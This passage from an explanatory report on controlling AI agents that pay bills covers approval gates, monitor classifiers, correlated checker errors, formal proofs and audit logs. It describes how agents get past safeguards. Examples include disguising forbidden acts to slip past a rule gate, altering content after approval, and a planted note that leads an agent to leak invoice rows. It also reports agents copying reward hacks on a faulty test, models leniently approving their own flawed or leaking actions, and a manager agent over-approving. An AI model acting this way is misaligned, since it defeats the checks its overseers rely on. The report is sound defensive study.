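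GitHub closes this gap by treating the person who gave the task much like an author. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that this person's approval doesn't count toward the required number, and another reviewer has to approve. In the notation above, GitHub compares the reviewer with *c*(Copilot) for that task. The rule needs a reliable record of who gave the task, which is easy to keep when people start the agent on GitHub. If a developer runs some other agent on a laptop and submits its code under a second account, GitHub has no such record.

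Copilot can now also approve pull requests. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), every Copilot review assesses whether the change is ready. This assessment doesn't affect the required approvals by itself, but a team can turn on a setting, off by default, that makes Copilot's approval count. In a repository that requires only one approval, a developer's change would then no longer need a second person. If the setting also applied to changes that Copilot had written, one developer could start the work and GitHub's AI would both write the change and approve it. A team that wants Copilot's assessment without this risk can leave the setting off or also require a person's approval.

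### A test of separate roles

Jing built and tested a system that divides an agent's work on a computer among four roles. The names differ from those in a purchase, but the system combines divided steps, approval and later review:

1. The planner, which is the agent, drafts an action, such as writing to a particular file.
2. The gate, a program with 17 rules, allows the action, refuses it or asks a person. If nobody answers in time, the gate refuses.
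3. The executor, the only role with the privileges to act, checks the approval again and runs the action.
4. The auditor reads the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved. It doesn't decide what runs.

The agent can't write to the gate, its rules or the log. Jing assumed an attacker with complete control of the agent and prepared 313 cases, including ordinary work, openly dangerous acts, tampering with approvals and deliberate faults. The main result comes from 117 of these cases, in which the agent disguises a forbidden act to get it past the rules.

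| Arrangement | Disguised acts that got through |
|---|---|
| No controls | 115 of 117 (98.3%) |
| A gate that checks the command's text | 51 of 117 (43.6%) |
| All four roles | 36 of 117 (30.8%) |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 9 of 117 (7.7%) |

The text-checking gate stopped 64 of the acts, and the sandbox stopped another 27. The rest of the four-role design accounts for only 15. So most of the protection in this test came from a rule checker and confinement by the operating system. The gate could refuse to let an agent delete a protected file, but it couldn't verify that 40 chairs had arrived, because it has no information of its own about the world.

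The last row is less certain than the others because Jing mostly predicted the sandbox's behaviour from a model of it. When Jing actually ran a subset, 5 of the 66 acts that could test the sandbox (7.6%) had an effect. This is close to the predicted rate, but the model had not predicted those five acts, so the agreement may be partly luck. A paired test of 88 runs with and without the sandbox is more convincing. Removing the sandbox let through 45 acts that it had stopped, and no act got through only when the sandbox was in place.

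The full system also refused 6 of 54 ordinary tasks (11.1%). The gate allowed all six, but the sandbox then blocked them, largely because the gate permitted work in a temporary folder where the sandbox didn't let the agent write. A firm could probably avoid some of these refusals by giving the gate and the sandbox the same list of permitted folders.

For comparison, Jing instructed three language models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, and asked them to judge 150 cases. By Jing's count, Claude Opus 5 let through 90% of the disguised acts, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 95% and GPT-6 Astra all of them. Jing counts a request for approval as if the agent had granted it, so a model that followed the instruction and asked still scores as a failure. GPT-6 Astra never refused outright, but it asked for approval in about a third of all its judgments, and an independent person might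 have stopped some of those acts. The figures are better evidence that the instruction gives little protection when an agent can approve its own requests than they are of how often models ignore it.

Jing applied the same count to the four-role system, so its 7.7% is a cautious figure. But the study covers only one machine and one author's own design. Because it leaves out agents that collude, it doesn't test the case in which two agents approve each other.

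### Approval of exact content, once

An approval protects the firm only if the approved action is the one that runs. Suppose the bookkeeper reads a payment file with one line, $4,800 to the chair vendor, and approves "payment file 31". Before the file goes to the bank, the agent changes an account number it believes is outdated. The file is still number 31, so a system that checks only the file number sends the money to an account nobody approved.

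To prevent this, a system can compute a digest of the file when the bookkeeper approves it. A digest is a short code calculated from every byte of the file, so in practice any change produces a different code. The executor computes the code again just before it acts and stops if the two differ. EffectMatch and SecureClaw, described above, similarly tie approvals to a particular change or request.

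Jing's first version lacked this check and compared the approval only with the description of the intended action, not with the file that would carry it out. In an actual run of seven tampering tests, two deleted a decoy file after somebody had altered the approved content. After the correction, none of the seven ran. Across 31 cases of tampering and misuse of approvals, adding the executor's own check of the file raised the number stopped from 19 to 28. The check made no difference to the 117 disguised acts, because the agent changes nothing after approval in those cases.

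An approval must also work only once, as in EffectMatch, or the unchanged payment file could go to the bank twice. An earlier version of Jing's system allowed some reuse and stopped 77.8% of attempts. With single-use approvals, it stopped all of them. The executor itself now marks an approval as used, because a separate program might fail and leave the approval open. Jing discovered both weaknesses by running the attacks rather than by reviewing the design.

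GitHub follows a similar rule for code. If somebody adds commits to a pull request after Copilot has approved it, GitHub dismisses the approval, as it does with a person's, and the reviewer has to look at the new version.

An action's exact content doesn't always determine what it will do. A script that pays every open invoice has the same digest on Monday and on Friday, but it pays different bills if new invoices arrive in between. The bookkeeper therefore has to approve the list of payments as well as the code, and the executor has to stop if the list has changed since approval.

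## How much a second check catches

Tying an approval to an exact list of payments ensures that the firm sends only what the bookkeeper approved, but the bookkeeper may have missed a wrong payment on the list. How many more errors a second check catches depends on how often each checker misses an error and how often both miss the same one.

### Two miss rates

Suppose the agent prepares 100 wrong payments in a year, and the bookkeeper and the manager each miss 20 of them. If they fail independently, the manager is as likely to miss a payment the bookkeeper missed as one the bookkeeper caught. The share of errors that both miss is then *pq*, where *p* is the share the first checker misses and *q* is the share the second misses. Here 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so four wrong payments get through.

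Some errors are hard for anyone to notice, such as a well-forged invoice. The two checkers' failures are then correlated, and the share that both miss is:

*pq* + *φ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

The correlation *φ* is 0 when the failures are independent. At 0.5, 12 of the 100 wrong payments get through. At 1, the manager misses the same 20 payments as the bookkeeper, so the second check catches no additional errors.

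A second checker also delays more correct payments. If the two wrongly reject shares *a* and *b* of the correct payments, again independently, the firm delays *a* + *b* − *ab* of them. Two checkers who each reject 5% of correct payments would together delay nearly 10%.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares human testers with an AI classifier on the same commands. In auto mode, the classifier, rather than the user, decides whether the coding agent's riskier actions may run. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, and partway through each session the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands and the classifier blocked 937.

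| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Of the 1,053 commands, the testers missed 86.4% and the classifier missed 11.0%. If their failures were independent, they would both miss the same 100 or so commands (0.864 × 0.110 × 1,053). They both missed 110, which gives a correlation of about 0.09 between their failures. Adding the classifier to the testers' check reduces the misses from 910 to 110, but the classifier alone misses only 116, so the testers catch just 6 commands that it doesn't.

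Correlation between the testers' misses and the classifier's explains only a small part of this. Even if their misses had been independent, the testers would have caught only 16 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, because they caught few commands overall. A reviewer who caught 80% of dangerous commands, independently of the classifier, would have reduced the 116 misses to 23.

The testers may have been less careful than developers usually are, since they weren't working on their own code and had little to lose. But they knew they were in an evaluation, though not what it measured, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product, shortly before making it the default for most subscribers. Finally, the table combines two separate sets of judgments, and a person who knows that a classifier has already allowed a command may look at it less closely, so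 the pair could do worse than the table indicates.

A classifier probably catches clearly dangerous commands more easily than commands that are wrong only because the user didn't ask for them. In an earlier Anthropic test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the company's agent had gone beyond the user's request. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request), which the classifier counted as permission to overwrite the code's history.

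Users know what they meant a task to include, so a careful user might catch many of these errors. The 52 cases can't show how many, because some came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action. The collection therefore favours errors that people notice.

The same test shows that a second check can also increase the number of misses. The classifier's fast first stage blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overreaching ones. A slower second stage then reviewed only the blocked actions and released those it classified as harmless. This reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The formula *pq* applies when either checker can block an action on its own. Here both stages must flag an action to block it, so a miss by either one lets the action through.

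### Attention over many approvals

Human reviewers can miss more as a session goes on. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This decline is usually called approval fatigue, and it happens because people who approve one harmless request after another stop reading them closely.

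Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but only 61% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks. The high rate for prompts is partly to be expected even from careful users, because most prompts concern safe commands. Plans are also less frequent and easier to judge than single commands. Users may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the gap doesn't directly measure how many mistakes they notice.

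Many users eventually stop reviewing commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. The most common problem, with 80 reports, was that the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, the prompt gave too little information. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run.

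Asking for approval more often can therefore make a system less safe, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, one of them dangerous. One filter sends all 500 to a person. Another sends only the five that look riskiest, and these include the dangerous action 80% of the time. Suppose also that the person catches 17% of dangerous actions among the first 50 requests and 5% after that, roughly as Anthropic's testers did. The person then stops the dangerous action on about 6% of days with the first filter and 14% with the second. The second filter does better as long as the five actions it sends include the dangerous one more than about 36% of the time.

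Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is consistent with the controlled study, but it is weaker evidence about what caused the difference, because users choose their own mode, people who approve commands by hand may do different work from those who don't, and a model graded the harm.

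### Double checks in hospitals and banks

For decades, hospitals have required two nurses to check certain medicines. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2020) had observers follow 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

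The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. In 92.5% of these cases, the check was "primed", meaning that one nurse shared information that could influence the other, such as a calculated dose. Only 36 checks (1.0%) were independent. The remaining 6.5% were incomplete or missing.

Where the hospital required double checks, they were not significantly associated with errors. The estimated odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the data are consistent with anything from 35% lower to 21% higher. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show much about how well those work. It mainly suggests that a second nurse who starts from the first nurse's answer does little to reduce errors.

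Nurses also double-checked 416 doses when they didn't have to, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. A nurse who asks for a check because something seems unusual may look harder than one who follows a routine, or nurses who volunteer for extra checks may be more careful in general. An observational study can't separate these explanations.

Other research hasn't settled whether double checks work. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, describe an earlier review that found three good-quality studies. One showed fewer errors with double checks, one showed no association, and one measured only whether nurses did the checks. Their own review lists reasons nurses skip checks or do them superficially, including interruptions, time pressure and having no colleague free. Two checkers may also each rely on the other, and a junior nurse may hesitate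 to question a senior one. The review recommends requiring independent checks mainly in higher-risk situations and providing enough staff to do them.

Banks have had similar failures. *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025) reports that in April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Two employees missed the error before a third caught it. According to Quartz, the first two were assigned to check the transaction, while the third noticed a problem with the bank's account balances more than an hour later. No money left the bank. The third employee caught the error by looking at the balances instead of the transaction, much as Clark and Wilson's verification procedure tests the books separately from the transaction that changed them.

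In August 2020, Citigroup meant to pay interest on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon but sent the lenders the principal too. Three people had approved the payment, and all three misunderstood the same setting in the payment software. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million, and a trial court let them keep it. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2022), an appeals court overturned that decision in September 2022, partly because the circumstances should have alerted the lenders to a mistake. The three approvals gave little protection because the approvers shared the same misunderstanding, so *φ* was close to 1 for this error.

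### Models that check models

AI models can read every request without getting tired, which makes them attractive as second checkers, but they often make the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even from different companies. This suggests that better models won't automatically be more independent checkers.

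A vote among several models has the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. To estimate how many independent votes a panel of *k* models is worth, Kohli used this formula, in which *φ̄* is the average correlation between two models' errors:

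*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ̄*)

With nine models and an average correlation *φ̄* of 0.391, *n* is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding models would hardly help, because *n* can't exceed 1/*φ̄*, which is about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

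These questions are often ambiguous, and a model counted as wrong if it disagreed with most people. Errors on clearer questions might be less correlated. But similar results appear elsewhere:

- On questions about Colombian law, models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the models knew the answer to 98.4% of the questions, but a vote couldn't identify which one.
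- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. By Kohli's formula, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

A second model can still be useful if its errors differ enough from the first's. For *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues had 37 models solve problems and judge their own and each other's answers. They measured the gain from a checker as the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus the solver's overall accuracy. If a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of the accepted answers are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Checkers from a different model family gave the largest gains, and models checking their own work gave the smallest. Problems in mathematics and logic benefited most, probably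 because a wrong step there is easier to identify than a wrong judgment about what a sentence means.

Stronger models gained little from checking themselves. Lu and colleagues suspect that these models already check their work as they solve a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 models but in 1% to 2% of answers from older models. A second check may therefore mostly repeat what the model has already done.

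A model also judges an action more leniently just after taking it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate the same action either in the conversation where they had produced it or in a new one. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a code change containing a planted security flaw if it reviewed the change in the original conversation. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation but 0 after leaking them itself.

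Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference, so the bias comes mainly from the conversation's structure. Starting the review in a new conversation is a fairly easy way to avoid it. Tests that use code the model didn't write can miss the bias, because it is strongest when models judge their own work.

### A manager agent and a shared record

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an AI agent called Claudius ran a small office shop. After Claudius lost money by giving discounts and free items too readily, Anthropic added a manager agent whose approval it needed for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But the manager approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop revenue too.

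The manager ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and, in Anthropic's view, shared many of its blind spots. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Anthropic changed the agents' tools and instructions during the same period, so it can't isolate the manager's effect on profits. It found it more useful to require Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before making an offer. The lookups gave Claudius new information, which the manager mostly did not.

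The formula *pq* also assumes that the number of errors doesn't depend on the checks. That assumption can fail when agents see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

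When the team's record included a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it included only honest work. The models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, usually one marked as rejected. Other agents could still see from the rejected work how to pass the test. In networks of 256 agents where the record included no verdicts, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

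Warnings greatly reduced cheating when nobody had accepted the cheat. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after an honest agent posted a warning, and 2 after a second warning. Once the cheat was listed as accepted in the record, 82% still cheated after a warning. To limit copying, a team could therefore remove rejected work from the shared record or attach an explanation of what was wrong with it.

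Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. It is unknown whether a payment agent would similarly copy a colleague's split payment. But a firm whose agents learn from past payments has a reason to remove improper ones from the examples, even if the bank has already processed them.

### Changes that help

A second checker is most useful when it has information the first lacked. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* with 80 volunteers who approved or refused an agent's requests. In one example, a user tells the agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A planted note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into `report.csv` and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The request seems fine on its own because the recipient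 is approved and the file name looks normal.

Each volunteer used one of four screens and judged six safe and six unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
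| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The last screen, which in the example would state that the attachment was built from the full invoice rows, did better than the log, but the difference could be due to chance. Half the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had more reason to stay alert than a bookkeeper who might see one bad payment in several hundred. Even with the best screen, they approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

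A second check can catch less when it receives more information from the party under review. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This prevents the agent from arguing for a bad action and keeps most planted instructions from reaching the classifier. When Anthropic included the omitted text in a test, the classifier became worse at detecting overreach. But without that text, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent found in a search result from one it made up.

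If the screen shows "Pay $4,800 on invoice 203?", the bookkeeper can agree without opening the invoice, much like the second nurse in a primed check. The firm could instead ask the bookkeeper to enter the invoice number and amount before seeing the agent's proposal, and have a program compare the two. If the agent had chosen invoice 230 by mistake, the program would show a mismatch. Entering the details takes longer, so it suits large or unusual payments better than routine ones.

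Reviewers can more easily make that extra effort if they have fewer, larger decisions to make. The bookkeeper could review the week's 40 payments in one list, with each vendor's total and any changed account numbers at the top, instead of approving them one by one. A $4,800 payment looks normal by itself, but the list would show that the same vendor is receiving two. The list should be short enough to read carefully, because one careless approval would release every payment on it. Anthropic advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, even in auto mode.

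Fixed rules should run before any of these reviews. A narrow tool such as `pay_invoice` can reject every payment above the open balance, so no reviewer has to notice it. A limit on the size of a credit would have stopped Citigroup's $81 trillion credit. Claude Code applies its fixed permission rules before its classifier runs, so the classifier has fewer actions to check.

Such rules reduce the work only if they decide in advance whether the agent may act. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), only 26 of the 140 rules users wrote allowed or forbade a type of action, and the other 114 told the agent to ask. Of the 148 actions that went beyond the task and still ran, users had approved 133 when asked. Forbidding access to private data would have blocked every unwanted action of that type and no necessary one. But three other types included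 both necessary and unwanted actions, so a single rule for each type would have either blocked necessary actions or let some unwanted ones through.

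## Certification, logs and audit

A computer can make sure that only `pay_invoice` changes the payment table, but someone has to certify that `pay_invoice` is a correct way to pay a bill. Newer checks also depend on certification, because someone has to decide that a monitor's rule is right, or that the expected changes given to EffectMatch are what the firm wants.

### Review, testing and proof

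A certifier can read the procedure, run it on examples or prove a theorem about it.

| Method | What it establishes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Review | A person who read the procedure found nothing wrong | The reader understood it and paid attention |
| Testing | The procedure gave the expected results on the inputs tried | Other inputs behave alike, and the expected results are right |
| Machine-checked proof | The procedure meets a written specification for every input the theorem covers | The specification, the model of the computer and the proof checker are right |

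Suppose a procedure called `record_receipt` adds customers' payments to the firm's cash balance, which is stored in cents as a signed 32-bit number. The largest such number is 2,147,483,647, so a payment that takes the balance above $21,474,836.47 typically turns it into a large negative number. A reviewer may miss this if the size of the number is set in another file, and tests with a balance of $50,000 would all pass. Trying to prove the procedure correct for every possible balance would expose the error, but only if the proof models 32-bit numbers. A proof that treats the balance as a whole number with no upper limit would succeed despite the error.

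Review can reveal a requirement that nobody has written down, which tests and proofs can't do. For example, a reviewer who knows the business may notice that `pay_invoice` never checks deliveries.

Fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, makes testing more thorough, but it needs a sign of failure to look for, such as a crash. A program that pays $480 instead of $4,800 may show no such sign. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) uses "logic bugs" to mean cases where software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, and reports that automated tools rarely detect them. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest methods worked best.

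*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of software that already had a proof. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library, and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original for any file under one gigabyte. The tester removed the proofs, so that Claude wouldn't assume the code was sound, and had it fuzz the program 105 million times. Claude found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it found two failures that the proofs didn't cover:

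- A 156-byte file that claims to contain several exabytes makes lean-zip run out of memory and crash. Nobody had proved anything about the part that reads file headers.
- A file that claims the largest possible size triggers an error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. The runtime adds 24 to the size, and in 64-bit arithmetic 24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) wraps around to 23. It then reserves about 23 bytes for far more data.

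### Two theorems from L3M

In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) describe an Amazon system that runs AI agents and carries out their tool calls. They wrote it in Lean so they could prove theorems about the code that actually runs, and they list what each theorem depends on.

One theorem concerns budgets. An agent can lend part of its allowance of model calls to agents it creates. If the parent's limit is *L*, the children receive *c*₁, *c*₂, … and the parent can still spend *A*, then:

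*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *A* ≤ *L*

For example, a parent with 100 calls that lends 30 and 50 has at most 20 left. The proof relies only on Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, but the theorem covers only a single batch of loans. If the first child finishes after using 20 of its 30 calls, the parent should get 10 back. If the system mistakenly returned all 30, the agents could make 120 calls in total without contradicting the theorem.

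Before a tool writes to a file, L3M saves the old contents in Git. Another theorem guarantees that restoring the file gives back exactly the bytes that the tool replaced. The theorem depends on the kernel and on an explicit assumption that Git returns the bytes it stored. It doesn't cover anything that has left the computer, such as a payment. The saved copies last only until Git clears out old data.

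Neither theorem shows whether the agent should have made the change. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no safety theorem for a whole session and only an informal argument that the separate checks work together. Most of their theorems concern limits on what an agent can reach or spend, so they belong with Clark and Wilson's enforcement rules. To certify `pay_invoice`, a firm would need a different theorem, one about invoices, payments and cash.

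### Cheaper proofs and the specification

Proofs about software used to be too expensive for most firms. The seL4 operating-system kernel, for example, took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-QED*). AI models have greatly reduced this cost. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A model that hallucinates can still do this work because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*).

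Instead of writing new specifications, the project used small test programs that developers had already written for fuzzing these libraries. Claude proved that each test program does not crash on any input under 64 MB. Lim and colleagues give an example of a bug that such a theorem can miss. A library lets other programs read data in pieces, but the test program reads only once, so the proof succeeds. A program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte input, however, receives 16 bytes from beyond the end, because the library compares each request with the total length instead of the length remaining.

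For 29 of the libraries, the test programs used an average of only 22.1% of the available functions. Lim and colleagues had agents write broader test programs that use 89.3% and try the permitted calls in any order. They haven't proved that the broader programs never crash, and they expect those proofs to be harder because each call can now depend on earlier ones. The existing proofs therefore took little effort partly because the theorems were narrow.

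In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) measured how much a good specification helps Claude Opus 4.8 solve real programming tasks from a set of 500. It solved 85.0% without a specification and 95.1% with a correct formal one. When it had to write its own specification and verify its code against it, it did no better than without one. The correct specifications came from software that had seen the right answers. Ma and colleagues screened them for hints, but the specifications may still have been more helpful than any a firm would have in advance.

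Ma and colleagues report that only 56% of the model's own specifications passed an audit. They also report failure rates of 51% for solved tasks and 92% for unsolved ones, which would imply a pass rate below half, so "about half" is the safest reading. The usual fault was to specify only part of the required behaviour. For `pay_invoice`, an incomplete specification might require only that payments and the open balance add up to the amount billed, which would be satisfied by a version that did not reduce cash.

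One way to find such gaps is to break a correct program on purpose. Ma and colleagues make small changes to the program, one at a time, and check that the verifier rejects each altered version. If the verifier accepts `pay_invoice` without the line that reduces cash, the specification needs a rule about cash. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) recommends reviewing and testing specifications, because a proof checker can't detect mistakes in them. People still need to review and test when they have a proof, but they can concentrate on the specification.

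Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, also argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. This seems right for a short procedure like `pay_invoice`. For large systems, the proofs are still hard too. In *Vero* (2026), GPT-5.5 satisfied 87.3% of individual specifications when it wrote both the code and the proofs, but completing all the specifications for a whole project was much harder.

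### Passing a check without doing the work

About a quarter of the Claude Opus 4.8 patches that passed every test in Ma and colleagues' study were still wrong for some input. The model couldn't see the tests, and code can pass because no test covers the case it gets wrong, so this result doesn't show that the model tried to cheat. But anyone who relied on the tests would have accepted the faulty code either way.

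A check on a payment agent can fail in the same way. Suppose a firm judges the agent by how few invoices are still open on Friday. The agent can lower that number by paying invoices, but also by cancelling disputed ones or recording credits that no vendor issued.

Hiding a check makes it harder for an agent to tailor its work to the check, but doesn't fill the check's gaps. If a check covers everything the firm wants, letting the agent read it can help, as the correct specifications did. Revealing an incomplete check is riskier, because an agent that can read the $5,000 limit on a bill, for example, can ask the vendor to split a larger bill.

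An agent should never be able to edit the check on its own work. Eisenach and colleagues point out that a change to L3M that breaks a theorem won't build unless it also weakens the theorem. They recommend that someone other than the agent control the specification and judge every change against it, including any new assumptions in the proofs. The project with Theorem faced a similar problem, because Claude was allowed to repair the libraries and could have rewritten one so that it trivially never crashed. According to Lim and colleagues, the project penalised such changes, gave credit for proving which inputs they affected, and audited all of them.

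### Agents that write their own tools

Clark and Wilson's rule E4 keeps the person who can certify a procedure from running it. An agent that writes code can blur these roles by creating a tool and using it minutes later.

The new tool needs certification if it can change data without going through a certified procedure. Suppose the bill-paying agent writes `pay_all_due`, which calls the certified procedure `pay_invoice` for every bill that is due. The agent can't use this tool to overpay a bill, because `pay_invoice` still handles each payment. But if the agent writes `fix_balance`, which edits the invoice table directly, it has written a new transformation procedure. Someone other than the agent must certify `fix_balance` before it touches live data, and the system must refuse to run it until then.

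L3M lets agents add tools like `pay_all_due` themselves. The agent writes a short Lean program that declares which kinds of access it uses, such as reading files or fetching web pages. Lean rejects the program if it uses anything it hasn't declared, and L3M gives the program only permissions the agent already has. The theorem behind this covers only the components the program names directly. For the rest, including the code that loads the program, Eisenach and colleagues rely on tests and informal argument.

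In their evaluation on 37 command-line tasks, agents limited to tools that were either reversible or restricted in advance solved 10 tasks (27.0%) when they could write such programs and 9 (24.3%) when they couldn't. Limiting a tool's permissions also doesn't make it correct. For example, `pay_all_due` could still pay every disputed bill in one run.

Build scripts list the commands that turn source code into a working program. L3M requires a person to approve each script by its content hash, a digest like the one used earlier to approve a payment file. The person reads the script, then runs a command that agents can't use, which computes the hash of the script, the files it includes and the other scripts it calls. L3M runs the script only while the hash still matches, so any later edit cancels the approval, even if it only corrects a comment. L3M also doesn't let the model supply any arguments.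 Unlike the approval of a payment, this approval can cover many runs because it certifies a procedure.

The hash covers only the files that went into it. If the script downloads another program each time it runs, that program can change without affecting the hash. Frequent small edits also lead to frequent approval requests, which can cause approval fatigue.

L3M also lets a firm divide building and running a program between two agents. One writes and compiles the program but can't run the result, and the other can run it but not change it. Compiling can itself execute code, so the first agent still needs a sandbox.

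Written instructions that agents reuse, often called skills, can spread a mistake the same way a faulty tool can. In L3M, an agent may edit its own copy of shared instructions, but only a person can publish a new version to the other agents.

### What a log entry must hold

Rule C4 requires a log that allows someone to reconstruct each act. The log line in `pay_invoice` holds the time, the caller, the invoice and the amount. That may be enough for a bookkeeper who can explain the payment later, but an agent's payment needs a fuller entry:

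| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Request | Payment request 3101, 14 March, 10:02 |
| Who acted, and for whom | Bill-paying agent, on a task from the bookkeeper |
| Procedure and version | `pay_invoice`, with the hash of its code |
| Arguments | Invoice 203, $4,800 |
| Values before and after | Open balance $4,800 → $0, cash $50,000 → $45,200 |
| Sources | The invoice and delivery record the agent read, with their hashes |
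| Approval | None required, or who approved and exactly what |
| Result | The bank's confirmation number |

The version matters because the firm may change `pay_invoice` in May, and an auditor checking a March payment needs the March code. With the old code and the arguments, the auditor can start from the last verified balances and replay every entry. If the replay ends with $45,200 in cash and the cash account shows $44,700, somebody has changed the account without using a logged procedure.

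The program should write the request to the log before it acts and add the result afterwards. If it crashes in between, the auditor can see that the result is missing and know to ask the bank what happened. L3M uses this order, and only the system can write an agent's log. Undoing a step adds a new entry and leaves the old one in place.

To make tampering detectable, each entry can include a digest of the one before it. If *e*ₖ is the content of entry *k* and *H* computes a digest, then:

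*h*ₖ = *H*(*e*ₖ, *h*ₖ₋₁)

Changing an old entry changes every later digest. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the firm should regularly copy the latest digest to a place that neither the agent nor the log's administrator can alter.

An agent's explanation is a poor substitute for a record of its sources because, as Eisenach and colleagues warn, a reason written by a model can omit where a value came from. L3M instead stores the messages and tool results from which it builds the model's input, so an auditor can recover nearly everything the model read. These records still don't fully explain why the model chose a particular action.

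### A valid record of an invented fact

Suppose the firm adds a certified `apply_credit` procedure, and the chair vendor writes, "We could take back five chairs if you don't need them." The agent misreads the offer as a completed return and calls `apply_credit(203, 600, "five chairs returned")`. The procedure reduces the debt from $4,800 to $4,200, makes the matching entry and writes a complete log line. The agent had permission, the books balance and a replay of the log gives the same result. But all 40 chairs are still in the office, and the firm still owes $4,800.

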